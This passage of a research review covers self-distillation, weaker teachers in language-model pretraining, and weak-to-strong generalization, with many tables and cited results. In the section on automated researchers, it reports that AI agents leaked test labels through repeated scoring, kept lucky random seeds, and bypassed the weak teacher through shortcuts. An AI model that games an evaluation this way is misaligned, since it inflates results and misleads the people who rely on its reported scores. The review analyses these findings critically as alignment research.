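| 20.88 | 17.52 |
| 19.08 | 16.79 |

The student beat every teacher, but with the two weakest teachers it did worse than it would have by training alone. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct labels in the loss and tuned the mixing weight and the temperature, which probably protected their students from bad teachers.

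*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) also provides evidence against this explanation. Training a teacher with label smoothing slightly lowered its error, to 0.59%, but made its student much worse, with an error of 0.91%. If soft labels helped only by being smooth, a smoother teacher should not harm its student this much.

### Combining different features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) attributes the gains to which features a network learns. Suppose each class has two identifying features, such as wheels and headlights for cars, and that 80% of images show both features of their class, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. A network that learns one feature per class can classify 90% of the training images. It then memorizes the remaining 10% instead of learning the second feature,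 so it scores 100% in training but only 90% on new images. The random seed determines which feature it learns.

Soft labels can reveal the teacher's features to the student. Some headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, so a teacher that recognizes cats by their eyes gives cars with such headlights a small probability of being cats. To match that probability, the student has to learn about cats' eyes. If its own random seed also leads it to recognize cats by their ears, it ends up with both features.

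This should happen for about half of the classes, which would cut the error from 10% to about 5%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a bound for a two-layer network that gives 5.2% with these numbers, close to this estimate. An ensemble of enough independently trained networks would have almost no error, because some of its networks would have learned each feature.

If this explanation is right, self-distillation should help only models that can learn new features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, six ordinary networks gained 1.5 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-100. Models with fixed features improved in only 3 of 13 comparisons, although each student was compared with the best of ten models, which made improvement harder to show. The fixed-feature result is some evidence against the regularization explanation, because the theory of Mobahi and colleagues is about models with fixed features. But it doesn't contradict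 that explanation, since more regularization helps only a model that has too little.

The feature explanation can't account for gains in linear regression, where there are no features to learn. And if every round of distillation adds features, accuracy should rise each time, but it rose in all three rounds in only two of the 12 settings that Pham and colleagues tried. Their teachers were already more than 94% accurate, though, so there may have been few useful features left to add.

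### Ensembles and flat minima

Averaging several born-again generations usually beats a single network, but Pham and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it does worse than averaging networks trained independently from scratch. This held for all three mixing weights they tried, though the gap was smaller when students relied less on their teachers. An ensemble helps because its members make different mistakes. In the born-again procedure, each new student resembled its teacher more closely than the last one had, so the later generations added little. Independent training is therefore the better choice for someone with enough compute to train and run several networks.

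Pham and colleagues suggest instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely affect its training loss, and such networks often do better on new data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, students from the first round of self-distillation reached flatter minima than their teachers.

Flatness did not track accuracy very well. Without extra data augmentation, self-distilled ResNet18 students were flatter than networks trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that seeks flat minima directly, but they were less accurate (at most 95.84% against 96.25%). On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher but not flatter. The second student was much flatter than the first but less accurate.

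### Students that exaggerate their teachers

None of these explanations works if the student copies its teacher exactly. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the two models' probabilities example by example in more than 20 image and text settings. The students differed systematically from their teachers, even on the training data and when both had the same architecture. When an image teacher was unsure about an example, its student was usually even less sure. In most text settings, students were more confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers were confident.

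Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the data first, so if training stops early, the teacher has only partly learned the weak ones. The student then learns from labels in which those patterns are already faint, and its own training also stops before it has learned them fully. They proved for linear regression that when a student has learned a strong pattern as well as its teacher, it has learned the weaker ones less well. Small neural networks behaved similarly.

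The result resembles the taxi example, with early stopping in place of the ridge penalty. Mobahi and colleagues concluded that early stopping and self-distillation have opposite effects in their setting, but under gradient descent, self-distillation strengthens the effect of early stopping.

In an experiment that links this exaggeration to accuracy, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a teacher on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels wrong. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, its student had even less, and the student's accuracy was about 3 points higher than the teacher's.

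Exaggeration hurts when the teacher has not yet learned important patterns. On CIFAR-100, self-distillation helped when the teacher had fitted all of the training images but hurt when it had fitted only half of them. The same problem may explain why self-distillation without labels fails on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, where the ResNet18 teacher classified only 78% of the training images correctly.

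Returning to the original labels partway through training helped students whose teachers had not fitted the data, and hurt those whose teachers had. Other results follow the same pattern. Yuan and colleagues kept the labels in the loss throughout, and their ResNet18 gained 0.58 points from self-distillation on ImageNet. Furlanello and colleagues' image students, whose teachers had generally fitted all the training images, did best without labels. Their language models, whose teachers were far from fitting the training text, improved only when the labels stayed in the loss. With labels, the larger model's perplexity fell from 71.9 to 68.6.

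## Can a smaller or less trained teacher improve the pretraining of a larger model?

A weaker teacher can modestly improve pretraining if its outputs get a small weight in the loss or if it is used only at the start. But running the teacher takes compute that could often help more if used to train the student on extra text. Lu and Liu provide the most detailed evidence.

### One student, 24 teachers

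Lu and Liu trained teachers in four sizes (0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters) on six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each of the 24 teachers taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which trained on 50 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each teacher, Lu and Liu tried six values of the mixing weight α (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1). The baseline was the same student at α = 0, with the same random seed and the same text in the same order.

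They evaluated the students in three ways:

- in-domain perplexity, on unseen pages from the training dataset
- out-of-distribution perplexity, on 11 other collections of text, including code, news and court judgments
- downstream accuracy, on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks

The table shows the percentage improvement over the baseline for seven of the teachers, using the best α for each measure. The baseline student's in-domain perplexity was 12.2.

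| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | In-domain | Out-of-distribution | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 10B | 21.2 | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% |
| 0.7B | 30B | 16.3 | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 0.7B | 300B | 12.5 | +0.9% | +4.4% | +1.5% |
| 8B | 10B | 12.8 | +0.3% | +1.6% | +0.9% |
| 1.7B | 50B | 12.1 | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B | 300B | 10.2 | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
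| 8B | 300B | 6.8 | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

Ten of the 24 teachers had a higher perplexity than the baseline student. Five of these improved the student on all three measures, three had mixed effects, and two made it worse on all three. Both harmful teachers were trained on only 10 billion tokens. Their students did best at α = 0.2, the lowest weight in the search, so a lower weight might have done less harm.

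A developer, though, has to use the same α for all three measures. When Lu and Liu chose one α per teacher, based on the average result over all 27 tests, only two of the ten weak teachers still improved all three measures. Four others improved results on unfamiliar text and the benchmarks but made in-domain perplexity worse.

In-domain performance dropped more for larger students. An 8-billion-parameter student with a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, both trained on 50 billion tokens, did 3.2% worse in-domain and 1.4% better out-of-distribution.

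### Are the differences larger than chance?

The gains in perplexity are probably larger than the noise between training runs. The same-size, same-data teacher and the baseline were trained in the same way, so the difference between them gives a rough idea of that noise. They differ by 0.3% in-domain and by an average of 0.2% out-of-distribution. The student's gains of 1.0% and 3.5% are well above that, and it improved on all 11 collections. Single collections are noisier, and the two identically trained models differ by 5.5% on one set of code. Every result is also relative to a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline would make all the teachers look better.

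The downstream results are much less reliable. Lu and Liu trained two models of each of the four sizes on 50 billion tokens without a teacher, and the average accuracies of two models of the same size differ by up to 0.7 percentage points, or 1.7%. That is more than the gain from the same-size teacher (1.5%) or from the small teacher with 30 billion tokens (1.3%).

The baseline student scores within 1.5 points of random guessing on five of the 15 benchmarks. Without those five, the small teacher's downstream gain falls from 1.3% to 0.2%.

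Choosing the best of six runs inflates the results further. Judging by the four pairs, the best of six equally good runs would be about 0.8% above their average by chance alone. This estimate is rough, but 0.8% is large compared with most of the downstream gains from weak teachers.

### Why weak teachers need a low mixing weight

A simple example shows what the teacher adds and what it costs. Suppose that the word after "The truck is" is "green" half of the time. A student could estimate this probability by counting, but if it has seen the phrase only n times, its count has a variance of 0.25/n. The teacher's estimate has no such random error, but it is off by a fixed amount b. A mixture of the two has an expected squared error of:

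(1 − α)² × 0.25/n + α² × b²

This is smallest when α = (0.25/n) / (0.25/n + b²).

| Times the student has seen the phrase | Best α if the teacher is off by 0.05 | Best α if the teacher is off by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

A worse teacher should get less weight, and any teacher should get less weight as the student sees more text. Real students also learn from similar phrases, so the exact numbers don't apply to them.

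Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, proved a bound on a language model's loss with the same trade-off. One part of the bound reflects random variation in the training loss, which shrinks as α rises. The other part is 4αM times the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, where M is the largest possible loss on a token. (The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so in the example it is simply b.)

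The experiments fit this account. Lu and Liu found that the best α was generally higher for better teachers. At α = 1, where the student never trains on the actual next token, all ten weak teachers made all three measures worse. Even the same-size, same-data teacher did harm (−5.9%, −5.6% and −0.9%). Across all 24 teachers and three measures, α = 1 was best in only two of 72 cases, both with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

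Lu and Liu also checked whether each correct next token was among the ten most likely tokens according to the baseline, the teacher, or both. Where it was in only the teacher's top ten, the student's perplexity was 30 to 40% better than the baseline's. Where it was in only the baseline's top ten, the student's perplexity was 55 to 65% worse, though a lower α limits this effect. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, 4.9% of tokens were in only the teacher's top ten, compared with 2.3% for a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher.

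This contrast probably overstates the teacher's influence. Any second model would tend to do better on the tokens that the first one got wrong, and worse on those it got right, even if neither had a teacher. Comparing the baseline with another model trained without a teacher would show how much of the contrast appears without one.

### Do stronger teachers ever teach worse?

Lu and Liu found that, among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one the same size as the student improved downstream accuracy by 4.3%, the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher by 3.5% and the 8-billion-parameter teacher by only 2.8%. They conclude that a teacher's compatibility with its student matters more than its strength.

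The evidence for this reversal is weak. The gap of 1.5 percentage points between the first and last teachers is about as large as the noise, and 1.1 points of it come from ANLI, a test of logical inference. The two students scored 35.9% and 30.3% on ANLI, where random guessing would score 33.3%. With a single α per teacher, the downstream gains are 3.2% and 2.8%. In another experiment, where the student also trained on 300 billion tokens and α was 0.2, the larger teacher did better (+3.1% against +1.0%).

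There is better evidence that the benefit of a very strong teacher levels off or declines. When the 8-billion-parameter teacher's training increased from 100 to 300 billion tokens, its student's out-of-distribution gain fell from 8.9% to 7.2%. Busbridge and colleagues also found that improving a teacher eventually made some students worse, an effect called the capacity gap. They found that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, which suggests that better teachers were harder for the student to imitate.

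### Using the teacher only at the start

If a weak teacher helps most before the student has seen much text, it makes sense to drop the teacher partway through training. Rawat and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 2.8-billion-parameter student. The teacher supplied two-thirds of the loss for the first 36,000 of 208,000 training steps, after which the student trained normally.

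| Model | Next tokens predicted correctly | Average score on 28 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 57.70% | 42.56 |
| Student without teacher | 58.99% | 47.32 |
| Student with teacher throughout | 58.46% | 44.39 |
| Student with teacher at the start | 59.10% | 47.94 |

Keeping the teacher throughout training clearly harmed the student, although it still beat its teacher. Dropping the teacher early gave a slightly better result than training without one.

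Results on a summarization task suggest why it matters when the teacher is removed. Rawat and colleagues sorted the examples from easy to hard by how well the teacher did on them. After 36,000 steps, the student trained with the teacher scored higher than the baseline on the easy examples (6.76 against 6.15 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary) but lower on the hard ones (0.58 against 0.71). By the end of training, the student whose teacher was removed partway through was ahead of the baseline on the easy examples and about level on the hard ones, while the student trained with the teacher throughout was behind on both.

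The method's main advantage is speed. With the teacher's help early in training, the student passed the baseline's final average score after 146,000 steps. Running the teacher adds about an eighth to the compute for each of the first 36,000 steps, so the total compute equals that of 150,500 ordinary steps, a saving of 28%.

The true saving may be smaller. Nearly all of the lead at step 146,000 comes from one task, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The taught student's average rose by only 0.08 points over the remaining 62,000 steps, so the baseline may also have been close to its final score well before the end.

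Early teaching also speeds up the training of image models. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (Li, Chai and Heide, 2026) used a weaker teacher until the student had matched its accuracy in two consecutive tests. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student with a 70.7%-accurate teacher reached 65% accuracy up to 4.8 times sooner than without a teacher, depending on the training algorithm. In the fastest case, the student's best accuracy was 77.1%, the same as without one. A developer who trains to the end therefore gains little from the faster start.

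### When is a teacher worth its compute?

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to 697 training runs that predicts a student's loss at α = 1. With their estimates filled in, and rounded, it is:

student's loss = T + T^(−2.55) × [1 + (T/(1.315 × B))^11.1]^(−47) × (2243/N^0.321 + 24181/D^0.637)^0.764

Here T is the teacher's loss, B is the loss the student would have without a teacher, N is the student's number of parameters, and D is its number of training tokens. For a student with 1.82 billion parameters and 36.4 billion tokens, B is about 2.25. The formula then gives:

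| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 2.00 | 2.18 |

Distillation neither helps nor hurts this student when the teacher's loss is about 0.05 below the student's own baseline. According to the formula, a teacher worse than the baseline can never help, because everything after the first T is positive, so the student's loss is always above the teacher's. The formula can't be exactly right, since some of the real students beat their teachers, but it agrees with Lu and Liu's results at α = 1, where all ten weak teachers failed. It doesn't cover lower mixing weights, which Busbridge and colleagues also found to work better when the teacher was particularly weak.

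A teacher also has to justify its cost. As a rough approximation of Busbridge and colleagues' cost formula, a model needs 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it. If the teacher has N_T parameters and D_T training tokens, the total cost is:

6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

The three terms are for training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. The last term drops out if the teacher already exists.

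Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher either already exists or has other uses. When they counted the compute used to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss. Counting the teacher's training would also cancel the 28% saving that Rawat and colleagues report. Their teacher took about half as much compute to train as the student, which brings the total to the equivalent of roughly 254,000 ordinary steps, compared with 208,000 without a teacher.

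Even an existing teacher has to beat the alternative of training the student on more text. Dividing the cost of running the teacher by the cost of training the student on one token shows how much more text the same compute would cover:

extra tokens = N_T × D / (3 × N)

As a rough comparison, Lu and Liu found that doubling the text from 50 to 100 billion tokens without a teacher improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model by 8% in-domain and 11% out-of-distribution. The last column assumes that smaller increases help in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text.

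| Existing teacher | Extra tokens for the same compute | Gain from teacher (in-domain, out-of-distribution) | Estimated gain from extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B parameters, 50B tokens | 17B | 1.0%, 3.5% | 3.3%, 4.6% |
| 0.7B parameters, 300B tokens | 7B | 0.9%, 4.4% | 1.5%, 2.1% |

Training on extra text is the better use of compute in three of the four comparisons. The exception is the small, long-trained teacher, which takes little compute to run and helps about twice as much on unfamiliar text. A weak teacher is also more attractive when a developer has run out of good training text, because the compute can't be used to train on more of it.

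## How well do strong models learn from labels written by weak models?

In pseudo-labelling, a technique older than large language models, a model guesses labels for unlabelled data and training treats the guesses as correct. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used it to train students at least as large as their teachers. Their first teacher, which was 85.0% accurate on ImageNet, labelled photographs from a collection of 300 million. A larger student trained on these labels and the original clean ones reached 87.6%. Two more rounds, with each student teaching the next, raised accuracy to 88.4%, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture without a teacher. The students had to match the teachers' labels despite added noise, such as distorted images and randomly disabled parts of the network. In a test with a smaller network,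 removing the noise on the unlabelled images cut the student's accuracy from 85.1% to 84.3%, barely above the teacher's 84.0%.

Students in weak-to-strong research have no clean labels. They usually beat their teachers anyway, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) ranges from almost 0 to almost 1, depending on the task and training method.

### The founding experiment

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. For each pair of models, they followed the same procedure:

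1. Split a dataset in half and fine-tune the small model on the first half, with clean labels. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the second half.
3. Fine-tune the large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on clean labels, to find the top of the PGR scale.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model had to find the best move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train assistants like ChatGPT, so this task is the closest of the three to real alignment work.

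| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language | above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
| Chess | near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when the models are close in size | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | roughly constant |

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but training on a teacher's labels didn't always help. On chess, some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same pretrained model without any fine-tuning. The pretraining data had already included many games between good players.

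Burns and colleagues improved the poor result on reward modelling somewhat by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the clean-label model the same extra training.

### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards the teacher's answer even when the student has good reason to disagree. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for agreeing with itself:

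loss = (1 − β) × CE(student, teacher's label) + β × CE(student, student's own hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and β is the weight on the student's own answer, which is "hardened" (rounded to 0 or 1). Like the distillation loss, this loss amounts to training on a blended target, (1 − β) × teacher's label + β × student's hardened answer.

Suppose a photograph shows a car. The teacher gives "car" a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.80, which hardens to 1. With plain fine-tuning, the target is 0.30, so the student moves towards the teacher's mistake. At β = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its own answer. This also happens when the student is wrong. If the student gives "car" a probability of 0.20, which hardens to 0, and the teacher gives it 0.70, the target is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175.

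The loss therefore helps only if the student's own answers are already fairly good. Burns and colleagues raised β gradually over the first fifth of training, from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. They also chose the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounded up to 1, because half of the correct answers were "yes". This trick is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes most of what language models write.

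With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The paper's introduction gives the first figure as about 0.5 for a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4, so the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. The confidence loss slightly hurt smaller students. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Burns and colleagues chose their settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and tried GPT-4 and most of the other datasets only afterwards.

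Many other ideas, including stronger weight decay, dropout and averaging the model's weights over training, brought no significant improvement. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80% were.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with two public models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, and found consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets. Of the training changes it tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently. These results support the basic finding more strongly than the jump to 0.8.

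### Teachers of intermediate size

If a small step from teacher to student works better than a large one, a chain of small steps might work better still. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a third, which taught the final student. Each student learned from a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

On chess, the chain gave a higher PGR than direct teaching, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This makes sense given the table above, because chess is the only task on which PGR fell as the gap between the models grew.

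### How often did students copy mistakes?

Burns and colleagues measured how often students gave the same answers as their teachers on test questions. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copies some of the teacher's mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right on 70% of questions, a student that copied no mistakes could agree with it on at most 70%. Agreement of 80% would mean the student copied at least a third of the teacher's mistakes.

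Larger students copied fewer of the weak model's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it trained on.

Students also copied their teachers more as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked, which requires clean labels to detect, would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15 compared with stopping when agreement with the teacher's labels peaked. With the confidence loss, the possible gain was only about 0.05, which suggests that this loss had already prevented much of the drop in accuracy.

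A student that gives a wrong answer may still contain the information needed for the right one. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the student's internal activations, using clean labels. On a subset of the language tasks, the classifier was 72% accurate with activations from the original pretrained model and 78% accurate with activations from a model fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on clean labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations.

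### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment on each of the two differences mentioned earlier: future models' skill at imitating their supervisors, and today's models' exposure to human-level answers in pretraining.

One experiment made imitation easy by adding the teacher's answer to every question, so the student could copy it without any skill. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 (± 0.11) with the confidence loss. Weak-to-strong generalization almost disappeared. This is a serious problem if future models can reliably predict their supervisors' answers.

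An experiment on the second difference used students that had learned from images without labels. The teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and only the last layer of each student was trainable.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with clean labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

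A student can therefore improve on its teacher without having seen answers to the task in pretraining. This is reassuring, but recognizing objects in photographs is very different from judging work that no person can check.

### Methods found by AI agents

In 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak teacher (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The student had to judge which of two chat responses was better and whether solutions to mathematics problems and pieces of code were correct.

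Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. The copies could run experiments, share findings and build on the researchers' code, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. When agents had no such suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, and Anthropic reports that their best PGR was almost three times the human result.

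### The noisy-channel method

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as a noisy channel, meaning a source that passes on the true answer but sometimes garbles it. The method estimates how often the teacher garbles each kind of example and corrects the labels accordingly. On the chat data, it works as follows:

1. Before any fine-tuning, ask the student which of the two responses, A or B, is better. Use several phrasings and both orders of the responses. The average strength of its preference gives a prior probability for A.
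2. Describe each example by the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between phrasings, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these features, estimate how likely the teacher is to choose B when A is really better, and when B is really better.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the prior, using Bayes' rule, to get a new soft label.
5. Fine-tune the student on the new labels. Then use its improved predictions to repeat the estimates in steps 3 and 4, and fine-tune again.

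Step 3 has no correct answers to work from, so it chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, averaging over both possible correct answers. For example, if the teacher's low-confidence labels often contradict the student's strong preferences, the method treats low-confidence labels as unreliable.

Suppose the student's prior probability that A is better is 0.7 and the teacher chooses B. In step 4, the new probability that A is better is 0.7 × P(B chosen if A is better), divided by the sum of that product and 0.3 × P(B chosen if B is better).

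| Teacher's reliability on such examples | Chance it chooses B if A is better | Chance it chooses B if B is better | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The student uses the teacher's answer when the teacher is reliable and its own when the teacher is not. The confidence loss also combines the two models' predictions, but it uses the same weighting for every example.

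Some of the other methods relied on the teacher even less. In one with a PGR of 0.93, an algorithm first searched the student's internal activations, without using any labels, for a direction that separated good responses from bad ones. The method then used the teacher's labels mainly to determine which end of that direction meant "good" and how much weight to give each example. A method can therefore achieve a high PGR even when the teacher adds very little beyond identifying the task.

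### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents had developed their methods on the chat data, so Wen and colleagues tried the two best methods on mathematics and code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. This method relied heavily on the student's answers before fine-tuning, which were much weaker on code.

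Wen and colleagues also tried the noisy-channel method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the prior, because the production model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, a prior of 0.5 would leave the teacher's choice of B in place unless the teacher was worse than chance. They asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B, and letting it reason first might have given a better prior.

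The production trial used the noisy-channel method, which had a PGR of 0.78, according to the technical report. Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe it as the agents' most effective method, but another method had a PGR of 0.97. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to transfer, but it doesn't show whether the method with the higher PGR would have done better.

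### How reliable is the figure of 0.97?

The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. This let them choose whatever happened to work on the test set. If chance alone makes the PGRs of equally good runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.13 above the average. Some agents went further by trying many random seeds, keeping the luckiest model and using it to train the next generation.

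Unlimited scoring also leaks the answers. An agent can change its prediction for a single test question and see whether PGR goes up or down, which reveals the correct label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about. A limit on submissions would have helped only if it was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Other shortcuts bypassed the teacher. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and looked for groups with more correct ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. It used the chat data for the main search partly because shortcuts were harder to find there.

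Lucky random seeds are unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, particularly as the best method also did well on mathematics, but they could easily explain the last 0.1 or 0.2. The comparison with human researchers also favors the agents, which had far more working hours and started from the researchers' results.

No group outside Anthropic appears to have published a replication, although the code and data are public. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up, scored similar agents on safety benchmarks instead of PGR, so it doesn't test these methods.

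### Learning to reason from a weaker model

A weak teacher can also write out its reasoning for the student to imitate. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, tested whether this could replace reinforcement learning, which improves a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers but takes a lot of compute. They report in their abstract that training students on weak teachers' reasoning recovered close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning.

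The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models that another project had already trained with reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in a set of competition mathematics problems. The students, which had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters and had not been trained with reinforcement learning, then learned to reproduce these solutions word by word. One version of the training used all the solutions, and another used only those with the correct final answer.

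The 94% figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, tested on the MATH benchmark. The student scored 60.2% before training and 80.2% after reinforcement learning. The table compares two measures for each teacher. One is the researchers' measure, which is PGR with the reinforcement-learning student at the top of the scale. The other is the share of the student's 20-point gain that the teacher recovered.

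| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's score | Solutions used | Student's score | Gap from teacher recovered | Gain over untrained student recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 32.2% | all | 52.0% | 41% | −41% |
| 0.5B | 32.2% | correct only | 69.2% | 77% | 45% |
| 1.5B | 59.0% | all | 71.2% | 58% | 55% |
| 1.5B | 59.0% | correct only | 79.0% | 94% | 94% |

In the first row, the student lost 8 points, but the researchers' measure is positive because the student still beat its very weak teacher. The best result also depends on clean labels, because removing the wrong solutions requires knowing the correct answers. Reinforcement learning needs those answers too, so comparing it with the best result is fair, but Burns and colleagues' students didn't have them.

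Even so, wrong solutions were surprisingly useful. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 70.2% when it trained only on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions with wrong final answers, almost as high as when it trained on all of the teacher's solutions. A solution can contain many correct steps and still end in a wrong answer, and the student may mainly have learned to work through problems at length.

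The teacher's training also mattered more than its size. The same student reached only 67.2% with a 32-billion-parameter teacher that had no reinforcement learning, compared with 71.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that had it. The weak teacher was therefore passing on habits it had learned from correct answers, and anyone starting from scratch would have to train the teacher this way first.

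On some benchmarks, the student even beat reinforcement learning, but these results are less reliable. On a set of 40 competition problems, it scored 62.5% against 57.5%, a difference of only two, and the researchers sampled just one answer per problem.

No other group seems to have replicated the experiment, though related work has broadly similar findings. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that a small Llama model learned substantially from reinforcement learning with weak supervision only if it had first trained on written-out reasoning. Training on solutions alone didn't have this effect. In *Allspark* (2026), a weak teacher and a strong student take turns continuing the reasoning on a problem, and the student gives the final answer. Only the teacher undergoes reinforcement learning, during which its partner is a small model, but it improved the accuracy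 of stronger students in various settings.

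## What lets a strong student correct a weak teacher's mistakes?

A strong student usually has enough capacity to copy every label its teacher writes, yet it often makes fewer mistakes than the teacher. Theorists have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply at once. Labels on similar examples can contradict the teacher's mistakes, training can stop before the student learns them, pretraining can supply better answers, and the loss can give doubtful labels less weight. The proofs all concern simplified models, and each mechanism fails under some conditions.

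### Similar examples outvote a mistake

Suppose a teacher labels 100 photographs of cars and mistakes 20 of them for garbage trucks. The student has good representations, so it places similar cars close together and gives them the same label. If it copies one of the teacher's mistakes, it also misclassifies similar cars that the teacher labelled correctly, which raises its training loss.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the condition for this expansion. Call the 20 mislabelled photographs bad and the other 80 good. Pick any group of bad photographs that isn't very small, and find all the good photographs that are neighbours of at least one of them. The data expand by a factor c if, for every such group:

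share of good photographs that are neighbours > c × share of bad photographs in the group

With c = 0.5, a student that copies all 20 mistakes also gets more than half of the good photographs wrong.

| Mistakes copied | Disagreements with teacher on bad photographs | Disagreements on good photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | more than 20 | more than 30 |
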